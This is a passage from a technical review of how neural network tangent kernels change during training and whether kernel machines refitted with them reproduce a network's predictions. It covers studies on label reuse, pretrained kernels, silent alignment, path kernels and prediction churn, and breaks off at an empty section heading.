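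The paper is inconsistent about how the learning rate affects the kernel's invariance to small shifts, rotations and zooms. In the abstract, introduction and discussion, Long writes that larger learning rates make the kernel more invariant. In the results section, Long writes the opposite, both for training on the original images and for training with the shifted and rotated ones. The results section describes the plots directly, so its version is more likely to be right, but neither version is safe to cite as a finding.

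On 3 against 8, the SVM in the learning-rate experiment had a lower test error than the network, even though the network had almost no training error. Long concludes that the network was not approximating the maximum-margin classifier for its after kernel. One therefore cannot assume that a network is equivalent to this classifier when training stops at an ordinary point. The result does not refute the theorem of Lyu and Li, because a training loss of 0.01 is far from the limit that the theorem describes. The two test errors converge in the 200-epoch runs, but this does not establish the equivalence, because two classifiers can have the same error rate and fail on different images.

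### When training makes the kernel worse

Neural networks do well on Long's problems. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) kept the CIFAR-10 photographs but replaced their labels. Each eigenfunction of the initial kernel assigns a number to every image, and they used the sign of that number as the label. The smaller an eigenfunction's eigenvalue, the harder the eigenfunction is to learn with the kernel.

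They trained several networks on these tasks, along with each network's linearisation at its starting weights. Both became less accurate as the eigenvalues fell, so the order of difficulty was much the same for both. But the linear models were considerably more accurate than the networks, the reverse of the usual result. On a second family of tasks, also constructed to suit the kernel, the networks were clearly more accurate, so labels that came from the kernel seem not to explain the first result by themselves. On a real task, separating the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five, some networks outperformed their linearisations mostly when the training set was large. A linearised network may therefore help predict which of two tasks is harder, but its accuracy is a poor guide to the network's.

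Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 on the 400th eigenfunction and fitted a linear model, without the constant term, to the network's gradient features at θ*. This model fitted the training labels much faster than a linear model on the initial features, but its test accuracy was much lower, about the same as the network's. After a few epochs of training, the kernel was already worse than the initial one. On the real division of CIFAR-10, however, training greatly improved the kernel for some architectures.

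The kernel's alignment with different functions helps to explain both outcomes. The alignment with a function g is the average of g(x) K(x, x') g(x') over pairs of images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on labels from the 500th eigenfunction and computed the kernel's alignment with each of the first 1,000. The alignment with the training target grew far more than any other, and the relative sizes of the rest hardly changed. Greater alignment with the target speeds up fitting in every case, but whether it lowers the test error depends on how well the network itself generalises on the task.

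### Using the labels twice

That finding exposes a weakness in the standard refitting experiment. Long, for example, trained the networks on all the training data and then fitted the SVMs to the same data. The test images are new, so the test error is a fair measure of the whole procedure. But reusing the training data makes it harder to draw conclusions about the features when an SVM matches the network.

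Consider an extreme case in which training adds only one thing to the initial kernel K₀, namely the network's own output as an extra feature with weight c:

K(x, x') = K₀(x, x') + c f(x) f(x').

Suppose that the network fits every training label exactly. Let f̂₀ be the prediction of kernel regression with K₀ and λ = 0, and let s = y · K₀(X, X)⁻¹ y, a number that is large when the labels are hard for the initial kernel. Refitting with K and λ = 0 then gives

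f̂(x) = (f̂₀(x) + cs f(x)) / (1 + cs).

The refitted machine is a weighted average of the initial kernel machine and the network. If cs = 9, the network gets 90% of the weight. As c grows, the machine approaches the network, even though every other feature is unchanged from before training.

The formula holds even if the network generalises poorly. If the network had memorised random labels, the refitted machine would reproduce the memorised function just as accurately. On a different task, this kernel would offer only one more feature than the initial kernel. Real after kernels change in more ways than this, but they change mainly by aligning with the training target, so the extreme case is close enough to reality that it needs to be ruled out.

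A first control is to train the network on half the data and fit the kernel machine to the other half. If the labels are coin flips, the network's output is then useless as a feature. But if the network has learned a task well, its output is still an excellent feature for the second half, so a good result would not show that anything else in the kernel had improved. To show that, the after kernel would have to beat a baseline made of the initial kernel plus the network's output, as in the formula above.

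Changing the task is a stricter control. One could take the kernel of a network trained on cats and dogs, fit it to ships and trucks, and compare it with the initial kernel on the same new labels. Another useful control would be to train a network on shuffled labels and fit its kernel to the true ones. Any gain over the initial kernel would then come from training on the images, since the shuffled labels carry no information about the true ones.

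### Kernels at pretrained weights

Experiments with pretrained networks come closest to testing the after kernel on a new task. The kernel at pretrained weights is an after kernel for the original training and an initial kernel for the new task. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) took residual networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and gave each a new random output layer. They then used the gradient features at those weights for kernel regression on four other image datasets. For comparison, they fine-tuned the whole network on each dataset and fitted a linear regression to the last layer's activations.

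| Network and new task | Error with last-layer activations | Error with the pretrained kernel | Error after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| ResNet-50 on Flowers-102 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| ResNet-101 on Food-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% |

The kernel came within 1.4 to 6 percentage points of fine-tuning. Label reuse cannot explain this, because the features were learned without the new labels. Although ImageNet includes many of the same kinds of object as the new tasks, this result is much better evidence for reusable features than a refit on the original training set.

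The errors with last-layer activations also contrast with Long's results, in which the last layer was usually about as good as the full kernel on the task that the network was trained for. On a new task the last layer was clearly worse, so the derivatives with respect to earlier weights seem to carry information that the last layer has dropped. The comparison is loose because the networks and datasets differ between the two papers.

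Wei and colleagues also compared pretrained with random weights by measuring how the squared error falls as the number of examples n grows. On CIFAR-10, it fell roughly as n^−0.162 for the pretrained kernel and n^−0.059 for the random one. At these rates, halving the error takes about 70 times more data with the pretrained kernel and more than 100,000 times more with the random one. Pretraining helped because the kernel's leading directions aligned better with the new labels. It did not help by reducing images to a few important directions, since the eigenvalues of the pretrained kernel fell off more slowly than those of the random one.

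Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, 2022) computed kernels at the pretrained weights of RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They turned 14 classification tasks into fill-in-the-blank problems. For a film review, the prompt adds "It was" and a blank, and the outputs are the logits of words such as "great" and "terrible". Each training set had only 16 or 64 examples per class.

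With 64 examples per class, the kernel reached 89.2% on one sentiment task, against 89.7% for fine-tuning. On sorting questions by type, where the prompt was just a colon, it reached 77.8% against 93.2%. The paper reports that the kernel consistently achieved at least 90% of the fine-tuned performance on 12 of the 14 tasks, although three tasks fall below that mark in the averages for plain stochastic gradient descent. On tasks where the gap between kernel and fine-tuning was about 3 points with a prompt, removing the prompt widened it to as much as 16 points.

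Malladi and colleagues note that an accurate kernel machine shows that the gradient features can solve the task, but fine-tuning may have solved it in another way. They therefore also checked whether the linearisation at the pretrained weights recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the kernel stayed roughly fixed. Eight tasks passed all the tests. On a news-topic task the kernel was consistently accurate, but fine-tuning with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, did not behave like a kernel method. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, and the one for a fixed kernel was generous, since it allowed an average relative change of up to 2. The eight tasks are therefore better evidence that fine-tuning was approximately linear than that the kernel stayed constant.

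### Predicting a kernel's error and training on the prediction

For a fixed kernel, one can estimate the test error of ridge regression from the training data alone. Wei and colleagues used generalised cross-validation (GCV), an estimator from the 1970s:

GCV = (mean squared training error) / (average of λ/(λ + κᵢ))²,

where the κᵢ are the eigenvalues of K(X, X). When κᵢ is much larger than λ, the machine can fit the labels freely along that eigenvector, and the term is close to zero. A machine with a great deal of freedom has a small training error, and dividing by a small number corrects for this. Across five combinations of dataset and network, the estimate had a correlation of at least 0.979 with the true error. A common alternative, based on the size of the fitted coefficients, was negatively correlated with the true error in all five.

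The theory behind GCV assumes that the training set is a fresh sample that was not used to choose the kernel. Refitting with an after kernel on its own training data breaks this assumption. In the coin-flip case above, GCV falls towards zero as c grows, while the real error stays at the level of guessing. Wei and colleagues avoided the problem because their kernels came from random weights or from pretraining on other data.

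*Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (Schwab, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of estimate as the training objective. KARE, the kernel alignment risk estimator, is algebraically the same as GCV for kernel ridge regression. The method keeps the network's architecture but uses gradient descent to adjust the weights to lower the kernel's KARE value, rather than to match the network's output to the labels. Ridge regression with the resulting kernel then makes the predictions. Because this tunes the kernel on the training labels, the final KARE value no longer reliably predicts the test error, and only held-out data can show whether the method works.

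In a simulated regression problem with 1,000 training examples and a network of 64 hidden neurons, the KARE kernel had the lowest error on held-out data in every setting, followed by the after kernel and then the network. The KARE kernel also had the lowest error on MNIST and a particle-physics dataset, again with 1,000 training examples, when the ridge penalty was well chosen. On a large collection of small classification datasets, average accuracy was 85.45% for the KARE kernel, 85.13% for the after kernel and 79.37% for the network.

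The appendix weakens that last comparison, because Schwab and colleagues report the kernel methods' highest out-of-sample accuracy over a grid of settings. Choosing settings by their test results inflates a method's measured accuracy, so the kernel methods' lead of about six points over the network is probably too large. The 0.32-point difference between the two kernels is too small to rank them. Still, the results suggest that ordinary training produces a kernel nearly as good as one optimised directly, at least on small datasets.

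Schwab and colleagues also tried adding a kernel correction to the network's output, which amounts to the anchored model with a ridge penalty. The plain refitted machine consistently did better, and they suggest that the network's output is redundant once the kernel is known. But when the network already fits its training set, the anchored model hardly differs from it, so the result largely repeats the finding that refitting beat the network. And the output may be redundant just because the after kernel already contains it, as in the weighted-average formula.

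### A test on superconductors

In a physics application, *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta, 2026) compares a neural network with ridge regression on the network's trained and untrained kernels. The network predicts the temperature below which a compound becomes superconducting, using only the proportion of each chemical element in the compound.

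| Method | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 2.11 K | 7.20 K |
| Trained kernel | 2.24 K | 7.61 K |
| Untrained kernel | 21.7 K | 31.9 K |

The trained kernel was only about 6% worse than the network on either measure. The tenfold gap to the untrained kernel is harder to interpret, because the untrained kernel did worse than predicting zero for every compound would have. Transition temperatures are never negative, so the mean absolute error of predicting zero equals the true average temperature. That average is at most about 19.6 K, since the network's average prediction was 17.5 K and its mean absolute error was 2.11 K. A regression that does worse than a constant prediction probably has a poor ridge penalty or some numerical problem, and the comparison exaggerates how much training improved the kernel.

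The paper also does not state how the compounds were divided into training and test sets. The data contain many slightly altered versions of the same compound, so a random division would put close variants of most test compounds in the training set and make the task easier for both the network and the trained kernel. The objection about using labels twice applies here too.

Kaplan and colleagues offer some evidence that the kernel contains more than the network's output. They measured distances between compounds in the space of gradient features and found that close neighbours could differ by about 20 K in transition temperature. If the output dominated the kernel, neighbours should have had similar temperatures. Many neighbours belonged to the same chemical family, and some clusters matched known types of superconductor. YbRh₂Si₂ was in the wider neighbourhood of CeCoIn₅. The two compounds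 share no elements, but physicists group them together because their electrons behave as if they were unusually heavy. The training labels did not include this property.

These are selected examples, and Kaplan and colleagues named the clusters by inspection after finding them. Some clusters had no clear chemical identity. A firmer test would be to fit both the trained kernel and a well-tuned untrained kernel to another measured property of the same compounds, holding out whole chemical families for testing.

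## How the kernel changes during training and what its final value leaves out

Most refitting experiments use the kernel from a single point in training, usually the end. Measuring the kernel throughout training shows when it acquires its useful structure and under what conditions the final kernel is enough to account for the trained function.

### The first epochs

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, followed the kernel of a ResNet-20, a small residual network, through 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. They compared the kernel matrices K and K' from two moments by the distance

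S = 1 − ⟨K, K'⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K'‖),

where ⟨K, K'⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. This is one minus a cosine similarity, so a kernel that merely doubles in size has moved a distance of zero. Dividing the distance between two kernels 0.4 epochs apart by the time between them gives the kernel velocity.

The kernel's velocity was high for the first two or three epochs, then stayed low but above zero. The pattern was the same in a run with a constant learning rate, so it does not depend on the late learning-rate cuts in standard training schedules, which could also slow the kernel.

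Fort and colleagues also copied the network at various epochs and trained two copies from each point on different random batches. Copies made in the first two or three epochs ended in separate regions of low error, with a barrier of high error on the straight line between their weights. Copies made later ended in the same region. The height of the barrier and the kernel velocity fell over the same period of training.

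One experiment tested how useful the kernel was at different points by stopping ordinary training at a checkpoint, replacing the network with its first-order expansion there, and training the expansion. After three or four epochs of ordinary training, the expansion's error was a third or less of the error from expanding at the starting weights. Expansions at checkpoints between epochs 30 and 90 matched the error the network reached after all 200 epochs of ordinary training.

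These expansions are anchored models, so a good result at a late checkpoint largely reflects the training the network has already had. Fort and colleagues also used the test error to choose when to stop the linearised training, which makes its results look slightly better than they should. The gain at epoch three or four is more informative, because most of the network's training is still to come.

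The network itself was then trained further from the same checkpoints at a very low learning rate. It still beat its expansion when training resumed from checkpoints in the first few epochs, but the advantage disappeared for later checkpoints. Large steps are therefore not the only reason linearisation fails early. In the first epochs, the gradient features change too much during training for the linearisation to hold, even when the weights move slowly.

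### Does the kernel settle?

In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran dispute the idea that the kernel changes quickly for a few epochs and then more slowly. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in 64,000 synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. They extracted the kernel at many points during training, each time fitting it to the whole training set and recording its test error.

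For about the first 140 batches, or half an epoch, the kernel barely improved and the network behaved like its linearisation at the starting weights. After that, the kernel's error fell in a straight line on a log-log plot of error against time. It was still falling at the same slope when the measurements ended at epoch 32, with the training error below 5%.

A straight line on log-log axes is a power law. Suppose the error is proportional to 1/√t after t epochs. It halves between epochs 1 and 4 and again between epochs 4 and 16. The proportional drop is the same in both intervals, but the average drop per epoch is eight times larger in the first, so on ordinary axes the curve seems to fall steeply and then flatten. Vyas and colleagues say that their results are compatible with the earlier experiments. Much of the disagreement is over whether "slower" refers to absolute or proportional change.

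Some of the difference between the two groups' results comes from what they measured. Kernel velocity measures how far the kernel turns, whether or not the turn helps, while Vyas and colleagues measure test error. Kernel velocity also exaggerates differences in turning speed because it is based on one minus the cosine of the angle, which is about half the square of the angle when the angle is small. A kernel that turns steadily at a tenth of the speed therefore has a hundredth of the kernel velocity. Fort and colleagues also trained anchored models as surrogates, while Vyas and colleagues refitted kernel machines.

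Fort and colleagues found that the kernel kept changing and improving after the first few epochs, though more slowly, and neither set of results shows that it stops. Their better evidence for a distinct change around epoch three is a separate measurement, the error barrier, which disappears at about that time.

### How the kernel depends on the amount of data

Vyas and colleagues also measured how test error falls with the number of training images n. They fitted curves of the form n^−β for the network and several kernels. The last column, calculated from β, gives the factor by which the training set must grow to halve the error.

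| Model | Exponent β | More data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | about 10 times |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | about 26 times |
| Initial kernel | 0.185 | about 42 times |
| After kernel of a network trained on 16,000 images | 0.103 | about 840 times |
| After kernel of a network trained on 64,000 images | 0.097 | about 1,300 times |

(The text of the paper gives 64,000 images for the last kernel, while a figure caption says 32,000.)

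The network's advantage over its initial kernel held across the widths and learning rates tested within the usual range. Tripling the learning rate raised the network's exponent to 0.333, and cutting the rate tenfold lowered the exponent to 0.262, which fits Long's hypothesis about large steps. With a fixed training set of a few thousand images or fewer, the network's error first fell as the layers widened and then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel.

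The after kernels have the worst exponents, probably because they already contain most of what the network learned from its 16,000 or more images. In the extreme case where the network's output is the dominant feature, a handful of examples is enough to find it, and further examples hardly help. The poor exponents do not make them worse kernels, and the one from the larger training set had the lower error of the two. The exponents show that error falls more slowly with added data for a kernel frozen at any stage than for a network that forms a new kernel from each larger training set. Consistent with this, when Vyas and colleagues fitted after kernels to only 500 images, the error kept falling as the network's own training set grew from about a thousand images to about a million.

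A kernel machine using the trained network's after kernel had an error close to the network's at every training set size n, whether it was fitted to the same n images as the network or to n fresh ones. Memorised labels therefore cannot explain this result, but the match could still arise because the network's output is one of the kernel's features.

### Alignment with the labels

Another way to follow the kernel is to measure how strongly it favours the target. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, use

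A = y · K(X, X) y / (‖K(X, X)‖ ‖y‖²),

which does not depend on the kernel's overall scale and reaches 1 when the matrix is proportional to the products yᵢyⱼ of the labels. They cite Baratin and colleagues (2021) and Shan and Bordelon (2021) among the studies which found that the kernel's eigenvectors align with the labels during training when the network learns features.

For example, suppose the network f(x) = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) is trained on the target x₁. Its initial kernel, 0.01 x₁x₁' + 0.02 x₂x₂', has an alignment of 0.01/√(0.01² + 0.02²), or about 0.45. The after kernel, 2 x₁x₁' + x₂x₂', has an alignment of 2/√5, or about 0.89. Training therefore doubles the alignment and makes the kernel about a hundred times larger. Whether the after kernel can account for the trained function depends on whether the change in alignment or the growth in size comes first.

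### Silent alignment

Atanasov and colleagues describe a case in which the final kernel is enough. Suppose that the kernel turns towards the task while it and the outputs are still tiny, and that from some moment τ onwards it only grows:

K at time t = g(t) K∞.

For the squared loss, gradient flow after τ then changes the output at the rate

df(x)/dt = −g(t) Σ K∞(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

The factor g(t) speeds up or slows down every output together, so it affects when they arrive but not where. The result is the same as for a constant kernel K∞ with the starting output f_τ:

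f(x) = K∞(x, X) K∞(X, X)⁻¹ y + [ f_τ(x) − K∞(x, X) K∞(X, X)⁻¹ f_τ(X) ].

This has the form of the infinite-width theorem, but the kernel now depends on the data. If the outputs at τ are close to zero, the bracket nearly vanishes and the trained network is ordinary kernel regression with its final kernel. Atanasov and colleagues call this silent alignment because the features form before the loss changes noticeably. With homogeneous activations, L layers and initial weights of size σ, the remaining error is of order σ^L. Weight decay is unnecessary because starting with small weights already removes the influence of their random initial values.

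The network with three weights can be solved exactly. Let it start from a = σ, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = σ, and let the two input coordinates be uncorrelated with variance 1. Then a² = w₁² + w₂² throughout training, and the kernel is

K(x, x') = a² [ x · x' + (u · x)(u · x') ],

where u is the unit vector in the direction of (w₁, w₂). The factor a² sets the scale, and the angle ψ between u and the target direction sets the shape. The angle starts at 90 degrees and obeys sin ψ = 1/cosh t. This equation does not contain σ, so the kernel turns equally fast from any starting size. The output does depend on σ, and its coefficient on x₁ is

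s / (1/σ² + t + s), where s = ½ sinh 2t.

A smaller start delays the output but not the turn.

| Starting size σ | Angle when the output reaches 10% of its target | Angle at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83° | 38° |
| 0.1 | 17° | 5.6° |
| 0.01 | 1.7° | 0.6° |

With σ = 1, nearly all the turning happens while the output is growing, whereas with σ = 0.01 it is almost over before the output has changed noticeably.

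Atanasov and colleagues derive the same two phases for two-layer linear networks of any width. If s now denotes the target's strength, alignment takes a time of order 1/s and fitting begins at around (1/s) log(s/σ²), so the separation between them grows only logarithmically as σ shrinks. In deeper networks both times scale the same way with σ, so shrinking σ does not increase the separation indefinitely, although it can still be large enough in practice.

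Linear networks are a weak test of the final-kernel formula because, as Atanasov and colleagues show, kernel regression gives the same final solution with the kernel from any point on the training trajectory. Their experiments on nonlinear networks are more informative. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 images of the digits 0 and 1. The kernel's alignment settled at about time 50, before the loss and the kernel's scale began to change at about time 300. Regression with the final kernel predicted the network's outputs on test images well, but regression with the initial kernel did not. In a residual network trained with Adam on 100 CIFAR-10 images, the kernel also aligned first, and the network's outputs correlated strongly with those of regression with its final kernel.

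Atanasov and colleagues had whitened all these images, transforming them so that the input directions were uncorrelated and had equal variance, which is far from true of ordinary photographs. Whitening matters because early gradients follow the correlation between inputs and labels, while the final function has to fit the labels themselves. Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂ and the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 4. The early gradient then pulls the weights (w₁, w₂) towards the direction (1, 4), but the solution lies along (1, 1), about 31 degrees away. The kernel therefore has to rotate while the loss is falling, instead of changing only in scale. Atanasov and colleagues found that without whitening the kernel's eigenvectors do change during this phase, and the network departs from its final-kernel machine.

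Learning features in sequence is another likely obstacle. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) study two-layer networks that start from very small weights, whose loss stays flat for long stretches and then drops sharply. During a flat stretch, inactive neurons slowly turn towards the part of the target that the active neurons do not yet fit. At each drop, one of the inactive neurons grows and adds a feature. Neurons that activate late are therefore still turning long after the loss has begun to fall, so the turning cannot all happen in a single silent phase at the start.

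### The path kernel

When the kernel keeps changing shape, one can account for the trained function by adding up the kernel's effect over the whole run. Under gradient flow,

df(x)/dt = −Σ ℓ'ᵢ(t) K_t(x, xᵢ),

where K_t and ℓ'ᵢ(t) are the empirical NTK and the loss derivative at time t. Integrating from the start to time T gives

f(x; θ_T) = f(x; θ₀) − Σ ∫₀ᵀ ℓ'ᵢ(t) K_t(x, xᵢ) dt.

Domingos turned this into a general claim in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). Define the path kernel P(x, xᵢ) as the integral of K_t(x, xᵢ) over the run. The trained model is then

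f(x; θ_T) = f(x; θ₀) + Σ cᵢ(x) P(x, xᵢ),

where cᵢ(x) is the average of −ℓ'ᵢ(t) over the run, and each moment counts in proportion to K_t(x, xᵢ).

The earlier example f(x; w) = w + w²x, with labels 1 and 3 at x = 0, shows what the path adds. Its gradient feature is always 1 at the training inputs and 1 + 2w at x = 1. As w moves from 0 to 2, the prediction at x = 1 changes by

∫₀² (1 + 2w) dw = 2 + 4 = 6,

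which is the network's actual output. Holding the feature at its initial value gives 2 and holding it at its final value gives 10, the same errors that the two fixed-kernel machines made.

For training in finite steps the integral is only approximate. With a learning rate of 0.25, the first step takes w from 0 to 1 and the remaining distance to 2 halves with every step after that. Multiplying each step by the feature at its start and adding up gives 4.67 instead of 6. Bell and colleagues (2023) gave an exact version. During a step the weights move in a straight line from θₖ to θₖ₊₁, so the change in the output is the step multiplied by the average gradient along that line:

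f(x; θₖ₊₁) − f(x; θₖ) = −η Σ ℓ'ᵢ φ̄ₖ(x) · φₖ(xᵢ).

Here φₖ(xᵢ) is the training example's gradient at the start of the step, and φ̄ₖ(x) is the test input's gradient averaged over the line. In the first step of the example, the average feature at x = 1 is 2, which gives the true change of 2. Using the feature at the start of the step would give 1. The formula is exact, but it treats training and test inputs differently, so swapping x and xᵢ can change its value.

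The main objection is that the coefficients cᵢ(x) depend on the test input, whereas an ordinary kernel machine has one fixed coefficient for each training example. If training in the worked example stops at time T = 1, the coefficient of the training example with label 1 is −0.14 for a test input at x = 0 and −0.28 for one at x = 1, because the kernel at x = 1 gives more weight to later times in training. When coefficients can vary with x, the form can represent almost any function. With a single training example and a kernel that is never zero, setting c₁(x) = f(x)/K(x, x₁) represents any function f. Atanasov and colleagues therefore do not consider the construction a traditional kernel method.

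The coefficients depend on the test input x only when one compresses the training run into a single kernel. In the integral before that step, the coefficient −ℓ'ᵢ(t) is the same for every test input, though each training example has a separate one at each moment. With the whole series of kernels, one can therefore use coefficients that do not depend on x.

Domingos contrasts the result with the usual view that deep networks discover representations, and describes the weights as a superposition of stored training examples. The result is consistent with both views, because training also changes the gradient features used to compute the path kernel.

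### Contributions that grow without limit

The integral splits the prediction into one term per training example, and attribution methods that follow the trajectory add up terms of this kind. The total is exact, but the individual terms can be unstable. In the same example, gradient flow gives w = 2 − 2e^(−2t). Once training has nearly converged, the contributions to the prediction at x = 1 are

5 − 5T for the example with label 1, and 1 + 5T for the example with label 3.

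The two terms add up to 6. They are −45 and 51 at T = 10, and −495 and 501 at T = 100, although the weights have hardly moved in between.

At w = 2, one label pulls the output down by 1 and the other pulls it up by 1. The two pulls cancel in the weights, but the decomposition keeps counting both. The same happens whenever training settles at a compromise between conflicting examples. Their errors never vanish, so the size of their scores depends on how long training runs. If all the training errors fall to zero exponentially fast, the terms converge.

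### Eigenvectors and known features

Alignment with the labels measures the kernel along only one direction. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, asks whether the leading eigenvectors correspond to features inside the network. An eigenvector of the kernel matrix assigns a number to each input, so one can compare it directly with a known feature.

One test used a two-layer network trained to add two whole numbers and take the remainder after division by 29. Researchers already know that such a network represents the numbers a and b as sine and cosine waves around a circle of 29 positions, then combines them into waves in a + b. The network also shows grokking, a delayed jump in generalisation. It fitted its training examples early, but its test accuracy rose from 0% to 100% only between epochs 75 and 100.

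The eigenvalues of the after kernel formed two distinct blocks of 56. The eigenvectors of the upper block spanned the waves in a and b separately, with an overlap of 27.54 out of a possible 28 for a. The lower block contained the waves in a + b, with an overlap of 26.53. Random directions had an overlap of about 1.8. The lower block's overlap started small and rose during training, fastest near the start of the jump.

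The upper block, however, existed before training. Lin attributes this to the architecture and the data. The first layer's part of the kernel is zero unless two inputs share a number in the same position, and all 29 numbers are interchangeable, so waves are approximate eigenvectors even at random weights. Finding a meaningful feature in an after kernel therefore does not show that the network learned it, so one has to check the initial kernel too.

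A one-layer transformer on the same task is a harder case because it uses only a few wave frequencies, which differ between random seeds. The leading eigenvectors from its output layer had an overlap of 3.97 out of 4 with the waves in a + b at the right frequencies. This overlap also rose fastest near the start of the jump.

In Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model, Lin compared the top 25 eigenvectors at each layer with the top 25 principal components of the activations, the directions along which they vary most. The inputs were 1,024 short passages from children's stories. Lin chose the best direction for each grammatical feature on half of the passages and scored it on the other half. The eigenvectors did better on all eight parts of speech and on five of six other features. For nouns, the eigenvectors scored 0.994 and the principal components 0.964, where 0.5 is chance and 1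 is perfect. This comparison uses one trained model, so it does not separate what training added to the kernel from what was already there. Lin also notes that the results are correlational, since no experiment changed the model along an eigenvector to see whether its behaviour changed.

### Kernels at chosen stages

In *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems*, Elmer, Krippendorf and Ubiali (2026) use the empirical NTK as a local diagnostic during a physics fit. Their network estimates the difference between the up and down quark distributions in a proton as a function of the share of the proton's momentum that a quark carries. They simulate the 248 data points from a known answer, with realistic experimental noise, so they can check each estimate against that answer.

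In one experiment, a network was linearised at epochs 0, 100 and 5,000, with the constant term kept. Each linear model was then fitted to the data with a penalty on the distance between its weights and the network's weights at that epoch. The model from epoch 0 underestimated the true function and missed its peak. Most of the improvement in the central estimate had occurred by epoch 100. Training to epoch 5,000 improved that estimate only slightly but narrowed the uncertainty in the region without data.

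Elmer and colleagues conclude that the trained kernel captures only part of the network's behaviour. These are again anchored models, so the good central estimate at epoch 5,000 is expected. The uncertainty is a stronger test of the kernel, and the choice of training stage had its largest effect there. They took all three kernels from a single network, so their uncertainty estimates do not include the variation between kernels from different random starts.

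They also mention earlier work on the same fitting problem, in which a different network's kernel stopped changing after an initial transient. They do not assume that theirs did, and that caution seems right given the conflicting evidence from image classification.

### What the last kernel does not record

The after kernel depends only on the final weights, so two runs that end at the same weights have the same after kernel, even if their training differed. For example, the model w + w²x reaches w = 2 when trained at x = 0 on either one example with label 2 or two examples with labels 1 and 3. With one example, that example contributes all of the model's output of 6 at x = 1. With two, their contributions to that output grow without bound in opposite directions as training continues.

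The order of the training data also cannot be recovered from the final kernel, even though it affects the kernel's value. Suppose the same model is trained once on each of the two examples, with a learning rate of 0.5. If label 1 comes first, w goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1.75. If label 3 comes first, w goes from 0 to 1.5 and then to 1.25. The gradient feature at x = 1 ends at 4.5 in the first case and 3.5 in the second.

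The after kernel also leaves out the optimiser's effect on training. Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients, so the kernel that describes its steps divides each weight's contribution by the same amount. For example, if two inputs have gradient features (10, 1) and (1, −5), their ordinary kernel value is 10 − 5 = 5, and a plain gradient step that raises the output on one input also raises it on the other. If Adam's divisors are 10 and 1, the value becomes 1 − 5 = −4, and a step that raises one output lowers the other. With momentum, part of each step comes from gradients at earlier weights. θ* includes neither the running averages nor these earlier gradients.

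In the experiments of Fort and colleagues, random differences between batches in the first two or three epochs were enough to lead copies of one network to separate regions. The final kernels of these copies differed more than those of copies made later in training. A copy's after kernel describes the region where the copy ended up, but not which batches led it there or how close it came to ending up elsewhere. Reconstructing that history requires checkpoints from the early epochs, the order of the batches and the optimiser's state.

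## Does the surrogate reproduce individual predictions?

A kernel machine refitted with the after kernel often has nearly the same test error as the network, but that isn't enough for it to explain the network's individual predictions. For example, if the network classifies a photograph as a horse and the surrogate classifies it as a truck, the surrogate cannot explain the network's answer.

### Equal accuracy without agreement

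Two classifiers that each misclassify 7% of the test images may fail on the same images or on entirely different ones, so they can disagree on 0% to 14% of the set. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, call this disagreement rate churn. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 five times. Accuracy varied by only about 0.1 percentage points around 91.7%, but two runs typically chose different classes for about 8% of the test images. Fixing the starting weights and the batch order reduced the disagreement to 3.7% on a GPU. Some disagreement remained because GPU calculations are not exactly repeatable.

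*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a rule of thumb that separately trained models disagree about as often as each of them errs. The ResNet-32 runs fit this rule, with an error of about 8.3% and a disagreement of about 8%. A network with 7% error should therefore disagree with a retrained copy of itself on roughly 7% of inputs. To count as a model of this particular network, a surrogate has to disagree with it on clearly fewer inputs than a retrained copy would.

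### The trace kernel

Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested the agreement directly. For a classifier with C classes, they replaced the C × C table of kernel values between two inputs with a single number, the trace NTK:

κ(x, x') = Σ_c φ_c(x) · φ_c(x') / (‖Φ(x)‖ ‖Φ(x')‖).

Here φ_c(x) is the gradient of the logit for class c at the final parameters, and Φ(x) is the concatenation of all C gradients. The numerator sums the diagonal of the table and drops the other entries, which describe how a training step on one class's logit changes another class's logit. The denominator turns the sum into a cosine, so identical inputs have a value of 1 and training examples with unusually long gradients do not dominate.

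The surrogate has one logit per class,

g_c(x) = Σᵢ W_ci κ(x, xᵢ) + b_c,

and a softmax turns these logits into probabilities. Engel and colleagues fitted the weights W and the constants b to the training labels with the cross-entropy loss, using the data on which the network had trained. The result is a refitted kernel machine with one added constant per class.

In theory, normalising the kernel can distort the surrogate's output, because dividing by the length of the test input's gradient rescales the whole output by a different amount for each input. Dividing by the length of a training example's gradient only rescales that example's coefficient. Even for a homogeneous network with a single output, where the unnormalised kernel formula is exact, the same expansion with the normalised kernel gives f(x)/‖φ(x)‖. This has the same sign as f(x) but can rank inputs differently by confidence.

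### Measuring agreement

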